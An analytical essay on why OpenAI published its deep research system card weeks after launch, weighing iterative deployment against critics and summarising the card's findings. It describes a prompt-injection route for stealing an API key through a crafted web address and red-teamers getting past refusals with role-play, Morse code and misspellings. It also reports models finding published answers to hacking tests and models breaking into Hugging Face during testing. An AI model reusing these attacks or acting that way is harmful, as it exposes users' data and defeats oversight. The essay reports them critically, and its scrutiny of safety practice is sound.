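OpenAI doesn't seem to have set out its case for publishing the deep research system card late in one place. The steps of the argument below draw on its launch post, the note it added the next day, the card itself, and *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), a progress report it issued five days after launch, ahead of an AI summit in Paris.

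1. OpenAI tests a product, rates its risk and reviews the results before any customer can use it. It tested deep research throughout development and did a final round of tests just before launch. A committee of the board oversees major releases and can delay one until OpenAI has resolved any safety concerns. The safeguards are therefore in place whether or not the public has read about them.
2. OpenAI then opens the product to a small group and watches it closely. Fewer users means fewer chances for harm, and the company can step in when it sees abuse.
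3. Real use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss. OpenAI can fix them before most customers arrive.
4. When the product is ready for a wide public, OpenAI publishes its findings. By then it can also report on any tests it ran after the first launch.

The first step matters most to OpenAI's defense, because it means Pro customers were using a tested product. But the first three steps concern who can use a product and when. OpenAI could follow all three and still publish a card on the first day, so it needs a separate justification for the fourth.

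### The line between Pro and everyone else

In its February 3 note, OpenAI tied the card to Plus users' access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had contacted the company for an explanation, gave a fuller version of the rule in *We're in Deep Research*. By his account, OpenAI believed it had to share safety information once a new model was available to Plus users, to Free users or through the API, but not when it was released only to Pro users. He said he had confirmation that OpenAI understood its obligations this way "going forward".

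This is Mowshowitz's account of what he was told. He didn't quote the rule or name the person who explained it, and the formal statement he did quote mentions only Plus users, so his account is the only source for the Free and API parts. He disagreed with the rule, though he thought API access differed in an important way from chatbot access. His account fits what OpenAI did three weeks later.

OpenAI described the timing slightly differently in its February 7 progress report, promising the card "before we expand access" without naming a tier. Access had already expanded to Pro users in Europe two days earlier, so OpenAI presumably meant before it expanded access to the cheaper plans.

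The reported rule fits OpenAI's releases of GPT-4.5 and Operator better than its release of GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 went to Pro subscribers and paying developers on the same day, so API access alone would have required a card. Operator went only to Pro subscribers and had a card anyway, which suggests that OpenAI sometimes publishes cards when the rule doesn't require them. Free users and developers had GPT-4o from the first day, but OpenAI took 87 days to publish its card. OpenAI either adopted the rule after 2024 or didn't follow it for GPT-4o.

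Mowshowitz doesn't mention the Team and Enterprise plans, so it is unclear whether a release to those customers counted as widening access. The release of Codex in May 2025 could have raised the question, since it went first to Pro, Team and Enterprise customers, but OpenAI published a system card addendum the same day.

### What OpenAI has written since

OpenAI appears to have neither publicly confirmed nor withdrawn the Plus, Free and API line. Its later policies use different terms for the timing.

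In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI promised to publish information about its test results for "major deployments", including the scope of the testing, the results in each tracked category and the reasoning behind the decision to release. OpenAI didn't define a major deployment or name an access tier, so a Pro-only launch might or might not count as one. It also didn't set a deadline for publishing.

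The technology site The Decoder took the new policy to mean that OpenAI would publish its reports on capabilities and safeguards alongside each new model launch. That goes further than the policy, under which OpenAI sends those reports to the Safety Advisory Group and may publish a redacted or summarized version.

OpenAI came closer to a timing rule in its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it wrote that it publishes details of its risk assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". It made no exception for expensive tiers or small groups. But "other reporting" could be a blog post, and OpenAI was describing its practice without promising a particular day.

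A month later, OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card at the start of a preview for a few trusted partners. OpenAI therefore seems to have stopped relying on the line for its flagship models, though it never announced a change.

### Iterative deployment

On launch day, OpenAI justified its plan for deep research by citing iterative deployment. It explained the principle more fully about a month later in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company argued that AI improves through a series of gradually more useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It said it deploys iteratively to understand safety and misuse better, give society time to adapt, and let people benefit from AI.

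OpenAI had made a similar argument earlier, after two years of selling access to GPT-3 and other models. It wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. The misuse it saw often differed from what it had feared most, and it also found weaknesses in its existing tests. This supports the third step of its case, although OpenAI was judging its own record.

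That experience may not apply as well to a big jump in ability. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often, with small changes each time. Deep research scored almost three times as high as o1 on Humanity's Last Exam, so OpenAI's experience with o1 was a weaker guide to deep research. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before a company has fully dealt with them.

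OpenAI's answer to Chaudhry is that it tested the product before launch, which is probably a reasonable answer for a product rated Medium. But in the introduction to the deep research card, OpenAI credits its own testing with showing where its methods could improve, and doesn't mention any lesson from the Pro customers who had been using the product for three weeks.

Iterative deployment also doesn't justify delaying a report. OpenAI can learn from customers' behavior without telling outsiders what it has found. Society can adapt to a new system only if people know what it can do, which is a reason to publish early.

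### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI first released a model in stages with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a much smaller version instead.

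The label came later. As MIT Technology Review recounted, OpenAI revised its position in May 2019 and began to call the plan a "staged release". OpenAI said the purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss their effects on society and evaluate the results of each stage. It published something substantial every time:

| Stage in 2019 | Parameters of the newly released model | What OpenAI published with it |
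|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Test scores and sample texts from the full model, a technical paper, and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A large set of outputs from all four model sizes, part of the training data, and a first analysis of how to detect the outputs |
| August | 774 million | A technical report, early results from outside research partners, and a legal agreement for sharing models |
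| November | 1.5 billion | Findings on credibility, misuse and bias, a program for detecting GPT-2's text, and a model card |

Outsiders could therefore study the full model's writing months before they could run it. In August, OpenAI also reported a study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious, and it withheld the full model for another three months.

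In November, OpenAI reported that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for text from the version already public. The small difference made the company more willing to release the full model.

GPT-2 is a good precedent for starting small but a poor one for holding back documentation. The best point in OpenAI's favor is that the model card, the item in the table most like a system card, appears only at the last stage. But by then OpenAI had been publishing its findings for nine months.

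The stages also differed in who could use the stronger system. In 2019, OpenAI released a weak model to everyone and held back the strong one, whereas in 2025 it offered the strong product to anyone in an eligible country who paid $200.

In the 2025 post, OpenAI presented the GPT-2 release as an example of "outsized caution" from a time when it expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, not as its model for iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 announcement, objected. Nolan reported him saying that the release foreshadowed iterative deployment and that OpenAI had released the model incrementally, "with lessons shared at each step". OpenAI's 2019 publications support his claim about sharing lessons. His claim is weaker if he means that the company planned the stages from the start, since in February 2019 it had promised only to discuss its strategy again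 in six months.

### Reasons that others supply

OpenAI said it started with Pro users because deep research takes a lot of computing power and because the company follows a principle of iterative deployment. Neither is a reason to delay the system card. Others have suggested explanations that fit the delay better, but OpenAI hasn't adopted them.

The simplest explanation is that the card took time to draft, which is probably why it wasn't ready on February 2. This is weaker as a justification, because OpenAI chose the launch date and could have waited or published a shorter first version.

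Mowshowitz had the impression that OpenAI rushed out deep research to change the conversation after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 to great attention in January 2025. He stressed that this was "completely unstated and not at all confirmed". OpenAI's launch post listed R1 among the models that deep research beat on Humanity's Last Exam, but it also listed models from Google, Anthropic and xAI, so the comparison is little evidence of a rush.

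A third possible reason is that a card might help people misuse the product. OpenAI acknowledged a similar risk when it released its detector for GPT-2 text, saying that adversaries could use it to evade detection. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI redact or summarize its disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property.

Caution about details is a good reason to leave them out of a card, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published the card on February 25 instead of February 2, unless the company fixed a specific weakness in between, which it hasn't said it did. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety concerns to reduce how much of its ordinary research it published but make sharing its safety research more important.

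### What the argument needs to be true

OpenAI's case depends on limited access lowering the risk. For everyday failings it almost certainly does, since fewer people receive invented facts or have their personal details gathered into a report. The risk of severe misuse depends more on who the users are. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts restricted access as a possible safeguard when the users aren't going to use the model to cause severe harm. A $200 payment doesn't establish that, and Mowshowitz pointed out that anyone could pay, perhaps through a VPN to disguise their location, and could open several accounts to get more queries. He still had some sympathy for the view that a product this slow, with so few queries, was mostly harmless.

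A leak can also widen a limited release. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service. Twelve days later, someone leaked the model's weights, the files needed to run it independently. Deep research was also a hosted service, but there is no sign that its weights leaked, so OpenAI could still have restricted or withdrawn it.

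OpenAI's case also depends on outsiders losing little by waiting. The 23-day delay was short compared with the weeks, months or even years that Solaiman says substantial research into a system's social effects can take. But OpenAI's rule set no maximum delay, so if the company had limited deep research to Pro subscribers for a year, it could have withheld the system card for a year too.

The delay also harms outsiders less if the unpublished findings contain nothing they could act on. A customer deciding whether to trust the product with private files might decide differently after reading about prompt injection, and a researcher might spot a flaw in a test while OpenAI was still deciding whether to widen access. How much the delay harmed them in February 2025 depends on what OpenAI already knew and had not yet told them.

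## The critics' position: publish before the first customer has access

Miles Brundage complained about the missing system card soon after deep research launched, though he also said he was excited to try the product. In his post, reproduced in *We're in Deep Research*, he pointed out that scores on Humanity's Last Exam had just doubled and that o3-mini was "already getting into potentially dangerous territory on some capabilities". He asked whether OpenAI had run only automated tests so far, with red teaming still to come, and whether the company would stop the release if red teaming later produced a High rating.

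OpenAI answered neither question in its February 3 note. It didn't mention red teaming or say what it would do about a later High result. Brundage got his first answer on February 25, when OpenAI listed external red teaming among the safety work it had done before release.

Other people suspected that OpenAI had not done the evaluations at all. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI releases deep research agent* linked to Brundage's complaint and asked, "No system card, no preparedness evaluations? Even though it uses o3?" According to OpenAI, it had done those evaluations, and one sentence in the launch post could have cleared this up.

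Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the product was safe and answered, "I mean, probably. But how would you know?" He objected that OpenAI had published no system card or discussion of red teaming and had not explained why. He thought this went strongly against the spirit of the pledges AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

Mowshowitz also saw a gap in the o3-mini card, because OpenAI seemed not to have used deep research when it tested the model. He argued that OpenAI should use the tool in all its future tests for severe risks, presumably because people would combine the two products.

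In April 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted Miranda Bogen, director of the AI governance lab at the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology. She saw "an emerging pattern" of AI developers launching models long before they published the documentation they had promised, or without publishing it at all. That week OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

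Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, accused the company in the same article of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was referring to a different promise, to test fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose). He was also glad that OpenAI had updated its framework, which he said probably took a lot of work and wasn't strictly required.

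### Four different demands

These critics don't all want the same thing. Brundage agreed that iterative deployment was valuable but objected to using it as a blanket excuse, writing that it doesn't mean "anything goes as long as it's 200/month". He complained that there wasn't "even any brief discussion of red teaming", which suggests that a few paragraphs on launch day would have done much to satisfy him. Zach Stein-Perlman had asked for even less for GPT-4o. He thought it would probably have been enough for OpenAI to admit the delay and explain its plan.

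| Demand | Who comes closest to making it | What OpenAI did for deep research |
|---|---|---|
| A full card some time before release | Adler, who wants companies to wait at least a few weeks | Published the card 23 days after release |
| A full card on launch day | Mowshowitz and Bogen | Published the card 23 days after release |
| A short notice on launch day, with the card later | Brundage | Published a notice one day late, without mentioning red teaming |
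| A public admission that the card is late, with a date or a plan | Stein-Perlman | Promised a card one day after launch, tied to Plus access instead of a date |

Adler fits the first row only loosely, because he was asking for time to test and didn't mention system cards. In *The State of AI Safety with Steven Adler* (Frazier and Adler, 2025), a podcast interview, he said that AI companies increasingly have only a few days between finishing a system and releasing it, while some worthwhile tests take much longer. A company that waited a few weeks to test would also have time to write a system card.

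Few of these critics explicitly support the strictest demand, that outsiders be able to read the card before anyone can buy the product. Most would have accepted publication on launch day.

OpenAI could have met the two milder demands with almost no extra work. It wrote the February 3 note within a day of launch. If it had put that text in the original post and added a sentence on red teaming, it would have answered the LessWrong commenter and the first of Brundage's questions. Mowshowitz would still have objected, because he had read that text and wasn't satisfied with it.

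Adler has similarly argued for openness about broken or abandoned promises. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quoted him saying that people can disagree about whether testing fine-tuned models is necessary, and that it is better for OpenAI to drop a commitment than to leave it in place and ignore it. He wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off. The same standard would have required OpenAI to publish its rule about Pro-only releases. Outsiders learned of that rule from Mowshowitz instead.

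*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, asks evaluators to give a timeline from running the tests to releasing the results and to say who received results at each stage. Even in a late card for deep research, that timeline would help readers separate what OpenAI knew on February 2 from what it learned during the next 23 days.

### Outsiders can't check a one-word rating

Until February 25, "Medium" was the only result OpenAI had published from its tests of deep research for severe risks. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the product had barely reached Medium or was close to High.

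The critics also had worries that the rating didn't address. The critic who wrote the LessWrong post was alarmed that OpenAI's training method, reinforcement learning on whole tasks, might lead a model to develop its own goals and protect them. The same discussion includes a plan to watch for evidence either way. But OpenAI's 2023 categories mostly covered what a model could do, so a Medium rating didn't help answer questions about its goals.

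Critics can dispute specific passages once a report is published. Fortune (2026) covered a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released with a safety report. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the model had reached High risk in cybersecurity and that OpenAI didn't appear to have added the safeguards its framework required at that level against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous and pointed to a passage in the safety report where it had tried to clarify it. Both sides were arguing about specific sentences, whereas with deep research, Brundage could only ask what OpenAI's sentences meant.

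OpenAI's defenders can reply that a system card also relies on the company's word, since outsiders can't rerun most of the tests in it. Some of the critics agree. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, complained that the data in the card for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, did not reflect the model OpenAI had released. He thought o1 had scored so poorly on many of the tests for severe risks that he wouldn't take those tests seriously as assessments.

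Brundage has come to a similar view of public documents in general. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he, Dreksler and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in the most capable systems. Public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether a company withheld bad results, and companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential. They propose giving independent auditors access to non-public information. Adler is one of the many co-authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in the paper.

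Later changes to a model can also make a good card out of date. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of nine AI providers, found that seven publish numerical safety results and six compare successive versions. The main gap, it argues, is that a model can change while its name stays the same, so customers can't be sure that the published results apply to what they are using.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a launch-day card would have proved deep research safe, but it does little to justify publishing one word. Mowshowitz could identify the problems with the o1 card because OpenAI had published it.

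### Publishing first might improve the decision

If OpenAI's staff know that outsiders will read the test results before customers get the product, they have a reason to fix embarrassing problems first. A card published three weeks after launch can only describe a release decision the company has already carried out.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Brundage and colleagues write that companies may invest in stronger safeguards earlier when they expect an independent review. They also describe how commercial deadlines can push safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off too soon. British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. But the institutes had early access to the models. A member of the public reading a card has much less information, so publication probably has a smaller effect.

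The timing also matters more here than for the other arguments. A card published with the product comes too late for readers to influence the launch. The Midas Project could object to GPT-5.3-Codex only after OpenAI had released it. To give outsiders a say, OpenAI would have to publish days or weeks ahead, which few of its critics have asked for. A same-day card could still make the company more careful before launch, because the staff would know that bad results were about to become public.

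A system card promised for a firm later date might work almost as well as one published before customers have access, but OpenAI gave no date when it promised a card for deep research.

Adler himself gives a good reason not to focus too much on release day. In the Frazier and Adler interview, he said the riskiest moments may come before release, when a company's own engineers first use a new model to write code, possibly including the code that keeps the model contained. If companies must pass many checks before release but none before internal use, they may put off both the checks and the release while still using the model themselves.

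In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, before any release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A system card published on launch day would not have prevented that. The incident is a reason to demand reports on internal use as well, but it doesn't strengthen the case for a late card. Deep research had already moved from internal use to paying customers.

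### Anyone with $200 could use it

Mowshowitz objected to the Pro-only line, saying deep research was "not that limited a release in terms of the biggest worries". *We're in Deep Research* collects early reactions that show how quickly some users put it to serious use. One subscriber expected to use up the month's 100 queries in a day. Another was researching treatments for a child's brain tumor. Derya Unutmaz, who had received early access, tried it on two cancer cases, one slightly outside his expertise, and judged both reports impeccable.

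One user who tested the product on a complex subject he knew well found about 90% of the answer coherent and 10% "total nonsense" that a non-expert couldn't have spotted. OpenAI's results on invented facts would have been useful in the first week to someone relying on the product for medical research.

OpenAI's launch-day warning about invented facts gave these customers some information, and the price and query limits kept their number down. Mowshowitz's point about access shows that the first customers were part of the public, but not that the card's lateness harmed any of them.

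### What happens under more pressure

Mowshowitz was most worried about the precedent. If OpenAI behaved this way under the pressure it faced in February 2025, he asked, how would it behave with higher stakes and much more pressure? His answer was "Presumably not so well." He did see an advantage in having the argument early, over a product that was probably safe.

Adler, speaking as an insider, told Frazier that an AI company's safety practices are "absolutely not" what it would choose without competitors close behind, because a company that slows down may lose its lead and, with it, its influence. He also doubts that companies reliably take even cheap safety measures. Free tests for sycophancy had been available since 2023, and he said OpenAI hadn't run them. Running them himself took an hour and cost about 20 cents.

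In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, told Goldman and Kahn that "competitive pressure—not safety" governs the company's decisions. The clause is about safeguards, though, and doesn't cover when OpenAI will publish its reports.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their 2023 pledges. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, against an average of 53%. A defender of the company could cite that score, but none of the study's 30 yes-or-no criteria covers how soon after a release a company published its report, so GPT-4o's card could earn full credit despite its 87-day lag. The study also counted only information published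 up to the end of 2024, before deep research was released.

OpenAI's later releases are better evidence. Competition intensified after February 2025, and the models became more dangerous if misused. Yet OpenAI published system cards on launch day for nearly all its major releases, including the limited preview of GPT-5.6. Mowshowitz's warning has so far been mostly wrong about publication dates, although the law and the critics themselves may be part of the reason OpenAI published on time.

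The pressure may have affected the testing instead, since a company in a hurry can publish its card on time by testing less. In July 2026, Axios reported that the pace of development and rising computing costs were straining the researchers who evaluate the most advanced models, just as the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

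## What the public could not read while deep research was on sale

How much outsiders lost by waiting 23 days for the card depends on whether it contained anything they could act on. OpenAI did some of the testing after the February 2 launch, so it may not have had every result by then. But the only result it published before February 25 was the word "Medium". In *We're in Deep Research*, Zvi Mowshowitz could add only that the model had gone through the company's internal committees.

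### What readers could infer from "Medium"

Readers could look up "Medium" in the 2023 Preparedness Framework, where an overall Medium meant that no category was High after safeguards. So OpenAI didn't believe that deep research gave people with only basic training meaningful help with a biological weapon, or that it could attack well-defended computer systems without human help.

Like the overall rating OpenAI gave GPT-4o, deep research's overall rating showed only that at least one of the four categories was Medium and the others were Medium or Low. Readers had to guess which categories were Medium, since fifteen different scorecards fit that description.

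Customers also couldn't tell from the rating how well deep research resisted hidden instructions on web pages, protected personal data or avoided inventing facts. The framework covers only catastrophic risks, so OpenAI could have given deep research the same rating however well its safeguards against these everyday problems worked.

Even someone who knew all four ratings could not have read the reasoning behind them. In the persuasion tests, for example, OpenAI asked people to grade arguments written by its models and by users of a Reddit debating forum. A typical argument from one of the models, deep research included, beat a randomly chosen human one about 80% to 90% of the time. OpenAI argued that deep research was still a poor tool for mass campaigns, partly because it was slow and had low query limits. Yet on launch day the company had promised paying users "significantly higher rate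 limits" soon. Had the system card been available in early February, a journalist could have asked whether this argument would hold once the limits went up.

### Hacking challenges and looked-up answers

Deep research was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested it on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, exercises from hacking competitions in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text called a flag. The model had a Linux machine with common hacking tools, and OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.

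Without browsing, the model solved 47% of the professional-level challenges, more than twice o3-mini's 21%. With browsing, it solved 70%. The gain at university level was even bigger, although browsing made little difference in most of OpenAI's other tests:

| Test | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 82% | 92% |
| Hacking challenges, university level | 55% | 91% |
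| Hacking challenges, professional level | 47% | 70% |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 27% | 28% |
| Specialist laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 68% | 72% |
| Fixing problems in real software | 68% | 68% |
| Winning at least a bronze medal in machine-learning contests | 11% | 11% |

OpenAI investigated the hacking scores and found that the model had often looked up the answers. People who solve these challenges sometimes publish explanations, and in many attempts the model found one that revealed crucial steps or the flag itself.

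OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found such help and recalculated the scores. Some challenges no longer had 12 usable attempts, so it switched to the success rate for a single attempt. On that measure, the professional-level score fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, the university-level score from 56.8% to 39%, and the high-school score from 62.9% to 59.1%. The recalculated scores were within the margin of error of the model's scores without a browser. The 47% figure is therefore a better guide to hacking skill than the 70% figure.

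In February, anyone relying on the o3-mini card, dated January 31, would have thought that OpenAI's newest reasoning model was still at Low. A company's security team that knew about the improvement might have fixed known flaws in its public systems sooner, or thought harder about what a moderately skilled attacker could now do.

Subscribers couldn't do everything the model did in the tests. They didn't get the machine with the hacking tools, and the Python environment in ChatGPT had no internet access, so they could ask for advice and code but would have had to carry out an attack themselves. OpenAI also noted that players in these competitions know a flaw exists and get a hint about how to approach it, whereas real attackers have to find a way in, combine several flaws and avoid detection. It concluded that releasing the model posed no significant risk to the general public.

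OpenAI had defined Medium partly by how much time a model saves skilled attackers, but in the card it reported how many puzzles the model solved. In discussing the results, it also didn't give the score that would have counted as High, so outsiders still couldn't work out how close deep research had come to High.

The discovery about looked-up answers was probably more useful to outside evaluators than the scores. Anyone who tested deep research on published questions in February risked measuring how well it could find the answers online. A footnote about leaked answers in OpenAI's launch post was a hint, but it concerned only GAIA, a test of real-world questions. OpenAI mentioned no such precaution for Humanity's Last Exam, which deep research also took with a browser. The 26.6% score wasn't necessarily inflated, but a reader of the card would have had good reason to ask whether it was.

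In the card, OpenAI described "informing the world about these improved cybersecurity capabilities" as a necessary part of preparing for High risk, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the hacking results private for three weeks after launch. With Astra's possible Critical rating in August 2026, OpenAI went public within a day and said it wanted to be transparent with the security community. It had a stronger reason to hurry then, because a possible Critical rating is much more urgent than a first Medium.

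### The biology warning

OpenAI wrote in the card that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That ability would count as High risk, and the company expected its models to reach that level soon. It encouraged others to prepare too, for example by improving physical security for the materials involved.

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, published less than four weeks earlier, had been more reassuring. It said that OpenAI's models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because this takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models couldn't yet replace. OpenAI rated both o3-mini and deep research Medium in this category, so someone who had read the January card and then saw "Medium" in the February 3 note would reasonably have assumed that little had changed.

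The evidence behind the warning was mixed. Biosecurity experts from Signature Science found deep research clearly better than o1 at connecting biological knowledge from different sources. Other experts, after limited use of the model, judged that it would not fully enable an average novice. Deep research found fewer errors in laboratory procedures than a typical scientist with a PhD, 28% compared with 42%. On a set of virology questions, the released version scored 55%, slightly below the 59% OpenAI had reported for o1. The released version refused to answer the most sensitive questions in the tests. OpenAI seems to have based its warning on how quickly its models were improving as well as on what deep research could do.

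OpenAI acted as if the forecast were right when it treated ChatGPT agent as High. It launched the agent 142 days after publishing the deep research card. If it had published the warning with deep research on February 2, biosecurity officials would have had 165 days' notice, so the delay shortened their notice by about a seventh.

An official could have used those 23 days to ask OpenAI for a briefing or start planning, though no government would have changed its rules on laboratory supplies in that time. OpenAI may have warned some governments privately. The card mattered to people who depended on public information because the next warning came much later. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI warned about bioweapons in June, only the month before it released ChatGPT agent.

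This warning was about OpenAI's models in general, so publishing it didn't require a finished card. OpenAI could have put a paragraph in the launch post if it had already reached this view, but the card gives no date for the judgment.

### Hidden instructions and private files

OpenAI's card explained how a website could get the contents of a private file attached to a query, a risk that customers attaching such files in February would have wanted to know about. If the file included an API key, a code that gives a program access to an online service, a web page could instruct the model to add the key to a web address and open it. Whoever ran the site at that address could then read the key. To prevent this, OpenAI stopped deep research from making up its own web addresses, which should protect the key even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

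OpenAI also trained the model to ignore hidden instructions and tested it against five kinds of attack. Across all five, about 30 of 986 text attacks succeeded before the safeguards and 1 of 985 afterward. Attacks that also used images succeeded more often before the safeguards, in about 18 of 161 cases, and the safeguards reduced this to 1 of 181.

These are good results, but they don't quite answer the customer's question. All five attacks were meant to change the model's answer, for instance by making it advertise a website or reply with the word "hacked". OpenAI reported no score for attempts to steal data. It also warned that some real attacks would be more advanced than those it tested.

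A customer who knew this could have deleted keys and passwords from a file before uploading it, or discussed the file in an ordinary chat without web research. Either would have taken a few minutes. Two sentences of advice in the launch post would have given customers most of what they needed. In that post, OpenAI invited customers to attach files and spreadsheets but didn't mention hidden instructions. In the February 3 note, it mentioned only risks associated with browsing.

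### Personal data and refusals

Weak privacy safeguards could do the most harm to people who weren't customers. A subscriber could ask deep research for a report on a neighbor or a former partner, who would probably never find out.

OpenAI tested how well the model followed its rules on personal data. On 55 requests written by people, the released version scored 0.96 out of 1. A version without safeguards scored 0.69, meaning it broke the rules in roughly three of every ten cases. On 200 machine-written requests, the released version scored 0.98 and the version without safeguards scored 0.78.

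European data protection authorities might have been interested, since Pro customers in Europe got access on February 5. They could have asked what the remaining failures looked like, or how OpenAI chose the entries on the blocklist it used as a second layer of protection. The card doesn't answer either question, but it would have told them that the failures and the blocklist existed.

During red teaming, one tester used deep research to find the social media accounts and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. Others got around some refusals with role-play, Morse code or deliberate misspellings. OpenAI also reran conversations it had chosen because they had gotten past o3-mini's safeguards. Deep research avoided unsafe answers in 50% of them, compared with 62% for o1 and 47% for GPT-4o.

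An outside evaluator with a Pro subscription could have tried the same tricks and reported any that still worked before Plus users got access. Malicious users could have read the list too, but the tricks are familiar, and OpenAI evidently didn't consider them too dangerous to publish on February 25, when it was about to give many more users access.

### Invented facts and missing facts

Customers knew from the launch post that deep research sometimes invented facts, though less often than earlier ChatGPT models. The card gave results from a set of questions about people, on which deep research invented answers 13% of the time, compared with 20% for o1 and 30% for GPT-4o. It answered correctly 86% of the time, compared with 55% for o1. OpenAI thought the 13% figure overstated the true rate, because the model had sometimes found newer information than the answer key contained.

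The same figures also suggest that deep research rarely left a question without a definite answer. If both percentages refer to the same questions, as they seem to, it did so for only about 1% of them, compared with 25% for o1. Web access explains much of the difference, since deep research could look up information that o1 lacked.

The card reports a similar result on a set of questions about stereotypes, where the correct answer is sometimes "unknown" because the text doesn't contain enough information. Deep research got 63% of those "unknown" questions right, compared with 96% for o1. It got 95% right when the text did contain the answer. OpenAI explained that deep research was much less likely to say it didn't know.

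OpenAI's launch-day warning about uncertainty already covered this in general terms. The card's numbers would have made the warning harder to overlook, but the practical advice would still have been to check the sources.

Customers could also learn about reliability from each other. FutureSearch, a company that evaluates AI research tools, first published *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) on February 19. It describes six failures on questions whose answers the testers knew. One question asked for the highest reported score on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Deep research answered 17.5%, but the correct figure was 34.5%. On another question, the model found and read an authoritative report on the market for alternative meat, then took a different figure from a worse source.

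In a third test, FutureSearch asked for a full table of a security company's products. Deep research listed 34 of 45 and filled in 118 of 170 cells correctly. FutureSearch thought omissions like these were particularly dangerous because the table looked complete. The software developer Simon Willison similarly wrote, on the day the card came out, that readers can catch most invented facts by checking the references but can't easily see what the model has left out.

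OpenAI's card gave no score for omissions, so customers could learn more about them from FutureSearch. But FutureSearch's six chosen failures don't show how often the product goes wrong, and OpenAI's larger tests are more useful for that.

Anyone with $200 could check the product's reliability this way. Outsiders couldn't run the version without safeguards or see the unpublished biology questions, so they depended on OpenAI for findings from either.

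### Whether the delay hurt anyone

A defender of OpenAI could object, with some justification, that these losses are hypothetical. Even Mowshowitz thought the product was probably safe. Most results for the released version were good, and many customers would have ignored the card. Even a careful reader might have kept using deep research in much the same way.

But this kind of harm is hard to notice. Someone whose neighbor had compiled a report on them probably wouldn't know, and a customer who got a bad recommendation because of a hidden instruction would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake. Even if a customer discovered a leak, it would be hard to blame the card's delay without showing that they would have read it in time and acted differently. OpenAI was monitoring the product for abuse and was in the best position to find such cases, but it didn't report in the card whether it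 had found any during those weeks.

A lack of known victims is decent evidence that nothing disastrous happened, but poor evidence about smaller harms. It also has little bearing on the biology warning, which was meant to help people prepare for later models.

Specialists can do a lot in three weeks if a company gives them something to examine. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. With some of the outer safeguards switched off, an early variant had rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, and SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after getting access. The variants with full safeguards had refused such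 requests from the start, so customers may never have been at risk.

SecureBio had access to unreleased variants, which is much more useful than a system card. A card published in early February 2025 would have given outsiders with ordinary subscriptions only some idea of where to look.

If OpenAI had held back the GPT-6.2 Astra system card in the same way, the public would have gone 23 days without its ratings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and the first High in AI self-improvement for any model OpenAI has released.

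## Whether waiting produces a more accurate system card

A late system card may be more accurate. On launch day, a company can report only the tests it has finished, and it may not have found the mistakes in them yet. If OpenAI used the 23 days after deep research launched to produce better test results, customers waited longer but got a more reliable document.

### The extra testing of deep research

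In the introduction to the deep research card, OpenAI wrote that before widening access it took time for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks". It didn't name the risks or date the results, so readers can't tell which results came after February 2.

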